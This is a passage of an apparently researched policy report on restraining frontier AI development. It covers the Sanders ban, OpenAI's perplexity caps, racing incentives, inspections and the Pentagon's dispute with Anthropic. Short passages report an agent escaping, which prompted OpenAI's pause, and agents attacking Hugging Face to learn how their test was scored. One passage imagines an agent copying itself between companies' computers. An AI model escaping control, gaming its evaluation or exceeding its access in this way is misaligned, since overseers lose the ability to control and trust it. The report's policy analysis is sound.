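| AI companies gain political influence | Yes | Evidence, since they already lobby against regulation |
| States refuse inspections | Yes | Forecast, though Barnett doubts leaders would accept them today |
| States don't expect punishment for violations | Yes | Forecast |
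| Power spreads beyond the United States and China, or the two go to war | With difficulty | Forecast |

The five developments that Barnett rates as almost impossible to reverse all concern knowledge or software, which people can copy. Three of the four reversible ones are political. A frightening accident could change leaders' minds about inspections within weeks, but people would still know how to train models efficiently.

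Several of these developments are worse in combination. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100 chips would need about 7.6 years to train the earlier example model, which requires 9.6 × 10^25 operations. If training became three times as efficient each year, after two years the same cluster could train an equally capable model in about ten months.

There is good evidence that chips are spreading and training is becoming cheaper, but much weaker evidence about when a catastrophically dangerous model will arrive, and the urgency of the argument depends on that timing. Barnett concedes that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance and concludes that governments should act early. That is sensible for measures that impose small burdens, but it is not enough to justify highly burdensome ones, because the same uncertainty would have justified a halt five years ago and could justify one indefinitely.

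### Sanders's ban

Bernie Sanders wants to stop development now. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. He announced the plan on September 3 and unveiled the bill with Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, on September 23. Another of his bills would give the public a half stake in the big AI companies.

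Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules and a review process in place. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves them.

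The definition of superintelligence could cause problems. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most researchers would call a system that merely matches people AGI. On the day Sanders announced his plan, OpenAI released Astra, which its president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as AGI. If a court found that it did, the ban would cover a model already on sale, and the new department would have to supervise its destruction. The summary's second test is whether a system could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is closer to the danger Sanders describes, but officials would struggle to measure it safely.

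The pause also has no fixed end, so a Congress that underfunded the new department could keep it in force for years.

Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Their support suggests that some people inside the industry share the fear, though a few endorsements don't show what most of their colleagues think. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Trump could veto the bill.

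### OpenAI's limits and how to measure them

On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed a more flexible cap in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before exceeding each limit, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

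Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI's proposal doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or describe a penalty. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its strongest models in September after an agent escaped. It adds that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind.

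The suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a passage and gives the four tokens that actually come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Its perplexity is:

(2 × 4 × 2 × 4)^(1/4) ≈ 2.8

The model's perplexity was about 2.8, meaning its uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about 2.8 equally likely tokens. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which here is about 1.04. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0. Since better models have lower losses, a cap on ability would set a minimum allowed loss.

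In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the losses of the company's own models to start the discussion. The first two columns below come from overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The third shows the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model with that loss gives to the correct next token.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
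| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

Very small improvements in prediction accompanied enormous changes in what models could do. This makes perplexity a sensitive measure but a safe limit hard to choose. As the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky noted, nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit of 0.70 might fall just before a dangerous ability appears or just after.

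A perplexity cap does avoid one problem with compute thresholds. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with a third of the compute, the model may fall below a compute threshold, but its perplexity stays the same, so the perplexity cap still applies.

The cap's main weakness is that it covers only pre-training. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all of the progress between them came from later training and from having models reason before answering. A cap set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed most of that progress.

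### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the losses of Anthropic's own models and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

His figures show that loss can miss differences in ability that arise after pre-training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 share a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of abilities, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If governments or companies capped only pre-training, Kaplan expects that developers would do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". His worry is reasonable, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever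 earns a high score, and July's agents attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how their test was scored.

Companies' losses also aren't comparable, because each company measures them on its own private code. Even on the same text, average loss can differ because models divide words into tokens differently. If two models have the same total loss of 80 on a passage, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their average losses are 0.8 and 1.0. A company could also stay above the floor by choosing a test text that is harder to predict. An outside evaluator would solve much of this by testing every model on the same secret text and measuring loss per character. The Rupture Brief notes that Kaplan's post discusses evaluators inside the companies, whereas OpenAI's essays don't mention outside checks.

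A perplexity cap would probably slow progress without stopping it. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. At that rate, if a dangerous level of ability were two years away, a cap imposed today would delay its arrival to almost four years from now. Ivanov warns that the result may not carry over to closed models, especially if developers put all their effort into the methods that remained legal.

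OpenAI's plan could use other measures besides perplexity. Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as based on loss "and other measurements", and a sensible version would test models directly on hacking, biology and AI research. Amodei's second essay on pacing AI adds a speed limit meant to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

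The three approaches differ most in who would enforce them. The last column describes an agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025 and that Barnett's plan builds on.

| | Sanders bill | OpenAI's limits | International agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it stops | Superintelligence for good, other advanced development for now | Models above each limit, until safeguards are ready | Training above a compute threshold, and research that undermines it |
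| Who checks | A new federal department | Nobody named | States check one another |
| What violators face | Prison or dissolution | Nothing specified | Pressure from other states, and force in extreme cases |
| Rivals abroad | The United States seeks agreements but pauses without waiting for them | Companies would have to join | States accept limits together |

OpenAI's version would be the easiest to start and to abandon. The Sanders bill could bind American companies even if they objected, but not Chinese ones. Only the international agreement tries to bind both, and it needs the consent of governments that don't trust each other.

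### Why rivals race

Several AI executives say they would slow down if others did. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were also pausing. In February, Amodei said much the same about other countries. These promises require little of the executives as long as nobody meets the condition, but a simple game shows why someone might make them sincerely.

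In a simple model, the United States and China each decide whether to build superintelligence or hold back. A country that builds it alone gains 10 from its lead, and the other loses 30 because it is at its rival's mercy. If both build it, neither gains a lead. Each project has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each country loses 100. The table gives the American result first.

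| | China holds back | China builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States holds back | 0, 0 | −35, 5 |
| United States builds | 5, −35 | −10, −10 |

The United States does better by building whatever China does. It gets 5 instead of 0 if China holds back, and −10 instead of −35 if China builds. China faces the same choice, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both build and get −10, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both held back.

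The incentives change if leaders think the risk is higher. At a 20% chance of catastrophe per project, a country that built alone would get 10 − 20 = −10, so it would rather hold back as long as its rival did. If the rival builds, however, holding back still gives a worse result (−50) than joining the race (−36). Each side then mainly wants assurance that the other will hold back. With these payoffs, mutual restraint becomes better than building alone once the risk passes 10%, so persuading leaders that the danger is real could help as much as a treaty clause.

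Inspections can help even at 5%. Suppose both countries agree to hold back, and inspectors catch a cheater in time for the other side to start building too. If inspectors catch a fraction *d* of cheaters, cheating on an honest partner is worth:

5 × (1 − *d*) − 10 × *d* = 5 − 15*d*

This is less than 0, the reward for honesty, once inspectors catch more than a third of cheaters. But a country's partner may cheat regardless. If inspectors catch 40% of cheaters, honesty is the better choice only if the country thinks the chance of its partner cheating is below about 6%. If they catch 90%, that threshold rises to about 77%. Mediocre inspections can therefore be enough for countries that trust each other, but rivals need very good ones.

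Inspections also have to be frequent. A data center like Huawei's Horinger site could train the example model in about five weeks, so inspectors who came every three months might arrive after the model was finished, and nobody could then prove it had been deleted. Continuous monitoring would be much better, provided both sides trusted the devices.

The game leaves out companies, other countries and the possibility that one side starts far ahead. It also treats each government as a single decision-maker that knows how large the risk is. Real leaders disagree about the risk, and one who puts it at 1% may not find the argument persuasive.

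### If the United States stopped alone

A country that stops alone can still delay the danger somewhat. Suppose a dangerous ability is two years away at the American pace and Chinese developers are four months behind. If the Chinese developers kept up the American pace on their own, an American halt would delay the danger by only four months. If they moved at half that pace, because they had fewer chips and no new American models to learn from, they would need four years and eight months, so the halt would delay the danger by two years and eight months.

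Nobody knows how quickly China would catch up if the United States halted development alone. China's shortage of chips would probably slow it down, but its developers have stayed only months behind, which suggests they could close the gap quickly. At either pace, the United States would lose its lead during the halt and some of its power to bargain for a joint one.

China also regulates its own AI companies. Since August 2023, services that generate content for the Chinese public and could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. This is stricter in one respect than American law, which requires no approval to release a chatbot. Belfield adds that a draft Chinese AI law would have given extra scrutiny to models above a compute threshold.

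But the Chinese rules mostly govern what public services may say, particularly about politics. They exempt models that companies don't offer to the public in China, so they do little about dangerous internal models. They also haven't produced strong safeguards against catastrophic misuse, as the tests of DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2 showed. A government safety framework from September 2025 discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but companies don't have to follow it.

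China's controls show that its government can restrain its companies, which matters for any agreement, but not that it would join one. An American president who assumed that China would never hold back could bring that about, because China would then have little reason to do so.

### A nuclear-style inspectorate

Belfield wants to build an agreement in stages, borrowing from the institutions that govern nuclear technology. He starts with domestic regulation. Developers would first tell their government about a planned frontier training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval before training, as companies already need approval to launch a rocket.

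An International AI Agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would then check that each country enforced such rules. It could grow out of the network of national AI safety institutes, starting with joint tests of models and eventually inspecting data centers. Like the IAEA, it would monitor safeguards and spread the benefits of the technology. Those benefits would give countries without frontier companies a reason to join.

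His Secure Chips Agreement corresponds to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and would reserve advanced chips for countries that passed the agency's checks. The fourth institution, the partnership between the United States, its allies and companies, would train frontier models at secure sites and gradually absorb other projects. Agreements with adversaries come last in the plan, so for years China could see the partnership as a larger and better-organized competitor.

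Nuclear arms control has a mixed record. Most countries that could build nuclear weapons have not done so. But Iraq ran a secret weapons program in the 1980s despite IAEA inspections, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The START treaties, which Barnett cites, are more encouraging, because the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But AI models are files that can be copied, which makes them harder to count than missiles, so the precedent supports inspecting chips more than inspecting models.

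Belfield admits that the case for his institutions would be much weaker if computing power stopped driving progress or developers could easily train models across scattered sites. He also expects the work to take years or decades. That pace was reasonable for nuclear energy but is too slow for a technology that OpenAI thinks could make another leap in 2027.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) describe a way to restrain rivals without their consent. They argue that a state which saw a rival about to gain overwhelming power through AI would sabotage the rival's project. It might start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and go as far as bombing data centers. Because each side could do this to the other, neither would dare bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM),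 after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

In the game above, the threat of sabotage would work like an inspection with a penalty. If a country expected sabotage to destroy its lead, building alone would no longer be worth 5. The main attraction of the threat is that it needs no treaty.

Critics, including researchers at RAND, doubt that MAIM is comparable to nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction deters a nuclear attack, which is visible, by threatening retaliation. MAIM requires a state to strike first, against a project whose progress it can only estimate. Cottier and Bye's satellite study of Horinger gave only a rough figure for its computing power, and satellite images cannot show what a model can do, so a state might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

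Sabotage could also fail to end the danger, because destroying a data center doesn't destroy copies of the weights elsewhere. An attack on another nuclear power's territory could also start a war. States that feared such attacks would have good reason to hide their chips, bury them or divide them among many sites, and each precaution would make a later agreement harder to verify.

Barnett accepts that an agreement might need the threat of force in extreme cases. Force would have a more limited role than in MAIM, because inspectors would first look for a specific violation of a rule that the accused state had accepted. That state would also have a way to prove its innocence, unlike a country facing a secret deadline for sabotage.

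### Preparing without an agreement

A single government can still do a lot to keep restraint possible. Barnett proposes that it locate existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and make developers disclose their models' abilities and any incidents. It could also fund research on monitoring that can distinguish training from ordinary use. The United States and China could begin by telling each other where their large data centers are, which satellites can mostly detect anyway.

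He expects these steps to cost relatively little, which seems right for most of them. The exception is the plan to keep chips easy to track by discouraging direct sales to small buyers and having them rent computing from large cloud companies instead. A university or hospital would then depend on a provider that could raise its prices or cut it off, and a handful of companies would control even more of the world's computing power.

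## What would keep a government from misusing these powers?

Every measure that gives officials power over AI companies also lets them use that power for reasons other than safety. A government might punish companies that criticize it, give its friends early access to the best models, dictate what models may say, or use AI to do things that people would refuse to do for it. The evidence for these four dangers varies a lot.

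| Danger | What has happened | What people fear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Punishing critics | The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after a contract dispute. One court called this retaliation, and another disagreed. | Companies stay quiet about risks to protect their business |
| Favoring allies | Officials have helped choose who gets new models, using criteria they haven't published | Access becomes a reward for political support |
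| Dictating speech | China controls what public chatbots say. The US government sets political conditions for models it buys. | A license depends on a model's opinions |
| Escaping checks | The Pentagon demanded AI without a supplier's limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons | A leader replaces people who might disobey with AI that won't |

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, describes what followed, and most of the facts are undisputed. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it a two-year agreement in July 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence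 but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

In fall 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law didn't account for what AI could do. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

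On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If he refused, Hegseth would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger, while the second treated it as essential to national security.

After Amodei refused, Trump told every federal agency on February 27 to stop using technology from Anthropic, which he called a "radical left, woke company". Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense, and he signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, wrote in an email to him about the contract that "we are very close here".

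The government's best argument is that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military fights, and that voters can't remove Amodei. Michael also doubted that the software would keep working, because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Media reports in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael says Anthropic proposed that officials phone the company when they needed an exception to its limits, which would work poorly in a battle.

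Anthropic replies that it can't interfere. Once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, the company can't see the prompts, change the model or switch it off, and the two limits exist only in the contract. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. In court, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't fully inspect. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that he didn't object to how it had used Claude in the operation.

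### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Lin ruled on August 27, 2026, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2-1 on September 25.

| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | A defense procurement law from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function |
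| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticizing it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one first, since nothing was urgent | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on doing business with contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own supply chain.

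The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the two courts disagree about the government's motive. Hegseth tied his threat to the contract term, so Anthropic could presumably have signed and gone on criticizing him, which supports the D.C. Circuit's view. But Michael complained in his memo justifying the designation about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and a ban on unrelated business did nothing to protect military systems. Both facts support Lin's view. Anthropic's refusal to sign probably started the dispute, and its criticism probably made the penalty harsher.

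Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought "manipulate" should mean something deceptive, like the sabotage listed beside it. Otherwise, she warned, Anthropic's replacement would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". A future secretary could also try to use the law against safeguards such as filters that block help with biological weapons, because these also deny a function and, under the majority's reading, a good motive is no defense.

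The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists fifteen outside briefs for Anthropic and one for the government. Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed one of the fifteen. The number of briefs shows how widely the designation alarmed people, though it doesn't settle what the law means.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)).

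Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, but it was still able to sell shares to the public in November. A startup that depended on military contracts might have signed on February 27 without anyone hearing about it.

### Was the June order legal?

The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 raised a different legal problem because it relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department require licenses for sending sensitive technology abroad. Lutnick could act quickly by sending Anthropic an "is informed" letter instead of issuing a public rule. The department had already sent Nvidia such letters about products bound for China, according to *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer. But Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes applying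 these laws to people who merely use a model as unprecedented.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, explains why this use may have been unlawful. Under the deemed export rule, a company needs a license only if it "releases" technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States. A Canadian in New York who asks Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the weights or the code. The department wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service that export rules don't cover. The problem is similar for customers abroad. Frontier models usually run on American servers, so the weights stay in the United States. Only access to an ability crosses the border, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* puts it.

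The department could reply that foreigners can copy some of a model's ability through distillation. That is a real concern, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing it. But the export rules already deal with something similar in ordinary software. Engineers can partly reconstruct a program's human-readable source code from the object code that computers run. Even so, giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, although giving them source code is.

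Alan Rozenshtein has also raised the possibility that a single answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. This avoids the problem of release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted the two models as a whole, including answers that contain no such information, such as those about cooking.

The military intelligence rule that Lutnick cited covers users from countries such as Russia and China, so it doesn't explain a restriction on Canadians. Another provision he cited allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That fits better, but it doesn't make using a model an export. The department would have had a stronger legal case if model weights had been on its list of controlled items, as they would have been under Biden's abandoned AI Diffusion Rule.

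Emergency sanctions law covers some cloud services, but Congress has barred its use against "informational materials", and a model's answers may count as such. The essay concludes that the order's legal basis was "novel and uncertain". Officials may have been right about the danger, but a later official may stretch the law in the same way for a worse reason.

Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued over the order, had built its product on Fable 5. Legion claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm in its June 23 complaint, filed in a federal court in Washington, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argues that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and emergency powers law allow (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)).

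There is no known ruling in Legion's lawsuit, and a court might never decide whether the order was legal. The department lifted the restrictions a week after Legion sued, so a judge might dismiss the case because there is no longer an order to cancel. Courts sometimes make an exception for short-lived orders, but Legion would have to show that it was reasonably likely to face another one. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from the usual rules for challenging agencies in court.

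### Favoritism, speech and obedience

Early access to a model can be worth a lot to a security company, so a government that helps choose the users can use access to do favors for companies. So far, the known disputes over access have been about security, such as a South Korean company's alleged ties to China. But the review framework is still unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether a list of users is based on security or loyalty. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the lack of a published framework also leaves it unclear whether developers may share their models with other governments.

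Amodei made a more direct accusation in an internal memo that leaked in March, writing that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic partly because the company hadn't supported Trump. OpenAI had announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. The timing looks bad, but Hegseth gave a simpler explanation, that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

China routinely controls what models say, and requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". The United States took a much milder step in July 2025, when Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that seek the truth and are ideologically neutral. A government can choose what it buys, but officials also decide what counts as neutral. A company that doesn't want to train two models may give everyone the version that officials prefer.

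Officials with the power to delay a model could privately ask for political changes to it. The licensing proposals in Congress concern catastrophic risks, not a model's political opinions. Lutnick's remark in June about Fable's "alignment" with American interests was worryingly vague, though the change Anthropic described was a filter for hacking requests.

The fourth danger, which is the most speculative and could be the worst, is that AI could replace many of the people leaders need to carry out their orders. Some of those people now refuse or talk to journalists. Suppose an agency wants to read 100 million private messages a day. If an analyst can read 500, the agency needs 200,000 analysts and could hardly keep the program secret. At 200 tokens per message, a model would have to read 20 billion tokens. At $1 per million tokens, that would cost $20,000 a day, and a few dozen people could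 run the program.

The Pentagon demanded only lawful uses, so the dispute isn't evidence that it planned illegal surveillance. Anthropic worried that too much surveillance might be legal. Restricting access to the best models could add to the danger of misuse, because the journalists and opposition lawyers who might expose an abuse would have weaker tools than the government.

### Would the Constitution allow licensing?

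*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how American courts would treat two policies: requiring approval before a company trains or releases a model, and classifying AI research. Mark and Scher favor restricting dangerous AI, which makes their warnings about legal obstacles more credible.

The First Amendment makes courts suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that stop speech before it happens. Mark and Scher think it probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not the weights. They draw on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case in which a researcher challenged the license he needed to publish an encryption program. The courts treated source code as expression because people use it to share ideas. Weights are more like object code, which only instructs a machine. The case doesn't bind other courts, though, and the Supreme Court has never settled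 the question. Text that people write with a model's help is probably protected too.

Mark and Scher expect courts to uphold an approval system with enough procedural protections, even if a model counted as speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that the censor must decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, and that court review must be prompt. Proposals for AI licenses usually reverse that burden by requiring the developer to show that its model is safe. A court might accept this reversal for a test of hacking ability, which doesn't involve opinions, but would be much less likely to accept it for a test of what a model says about politics.

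Classifying research is much harder to defend, because a scientific paper is plainly speech. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. As precedent, Mark and Scher cite the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts some nuclear information even when private researchers produce it. In 1979 a judge relied on that law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

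A government's case for keeping the design of a hydrogen bomb secret is about as strong as such a case could be. Its case for restricting a paper on more efficient AI training would be weaker, because any harm would depend on what other people later built. Barnett's proposed restrictions on such research would therefore have trouble in American courts, even if he is right that they are necessary.

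The other constitutional problem is delegation. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency can't decide matters of vast economic or political importance unless Congress has clearly given it the power. Mark and Scher conclude that licensing would need a new statute. They also warn that the ordinary rulemaking process may be too slow for AI. Congress could respond by letting an agency update its tests quickly, while specifying in the statute which dangers justify blocking a model.

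### How the safeguards performed

Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, opposes an AI version of the Food and Drug Administration but thinks the present system may be worse. A drug regulator at least has to decide on technical grounds, give public reasons and hear appeals. He wants Congress to set clear limits on what officials can do and why. The two cases of 2026 are a useful test of the safeguards that people usually propose:

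| Safeguard | Pentagon designation | June order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published criteria | Two laws, with different definitions | None for when a model is too dangerous |
| Written reasons | A four-page memo | None in the letter |
| Report to Congress | Letters that didn't discuss milder measures | House members relied on public accounts |
| Court review | Rulings after about six and seven months | No known ruling |
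| Expiry date | None | None |
| Decision maker insulated from the president | No | No |

The reports to Congress seem to have achieved the least, since Hegseth sent his letters and went ahead. The written reasons were more useful because Lin could compare them with what officials had said and done. The 2010 law required Hegseth to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and Lin found nothing in the record about which measures he had considered.

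The laws' definitions mattered at least as much, since Anthropic won under a law about adversaries but lost under one about "any person". *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment*, an eyewitness account from July 2026, mentions a defense bill that would forbid designating an American company for declining contract terms. That would be a good rule, but Congress would have to add it to both laws, or the next secretary could use the law without it.

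Congress could also require that someone other than the officials buying from a company decide whether it is a security risk. Michael negotiated the contract with Anthropic and then wrote the memo explaining why the company was a threat. An independent body would have had less reason to treat a difficult negotiation as a security risk.

An agency whose leaders the president can't easily fire would be a stronger protection, but the courts may not allow it. In 2020, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress couldn't give this protection to the single director of the federal consumer finance agency. A commission with several members might do better in court, though its protection could also be challenged. Voters would also have less influence over an independent agency that made very important decisions, while companies could still try to capture it. Dividing the work would reduce dependence on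 any one official. Technical staff could publish their findings, a political appointee could decide, and a judge could review the decision.

### Secrecy and speed

Officials can fairly object that some evidence must stay secret and that some dangers require immediate action. But the review procedure itself doesn't need to be secret, and a judge can read the evidence in private, as judges already do on the court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance. That court usually hears only from the government and approves nearly all its requests, so an AI developer should have a lawyer with a security clearance to contest the government's case.

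An urgent order may have to take effect before it is reviewed, but it should still be reviewed. Suppose a president shuts down a rival's model out of spite, at a cost of $200 million a day. If the courts take six months to end the order, it costs about $36 billion. If it expires after three days unless a judge extends it, and the judge refuses, it costs $600 million. A judge might also end a justified order too soon, which is another reason to require less evidence early on.

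Even a well-designed law could fail if officials can get the same result by asking informally. OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, which left no order for anyone to challenge. Officials will make requests instead of issuing formal orders if only the orders require reasons and review by a judge. Congress could require agencies to record every request to delay or restrict a model, send the records to congressional committees each quarter, and publish them a year later.

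### When everything is an emergency

RUSI warns against treating AI as an emergency outside ordinary politics. Political scientists call this securitization, in which a leader describes something as a threat to survival and people then accept measures they would normally reject. Judges may also defer more to the government. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's designation, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

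Emergencies can also last a long time. President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year for more than four decades. An expiry date is therefore a weak safeguard if the official who gave the order can also renew it.

Some AI dangers would be real emergencies, such as an agent copying itself from one company's computers to another's. But deciding how to test models, who gets them first and what a developer must disclose takes months anyway, which is enough time for Congress to debate the rules in public.
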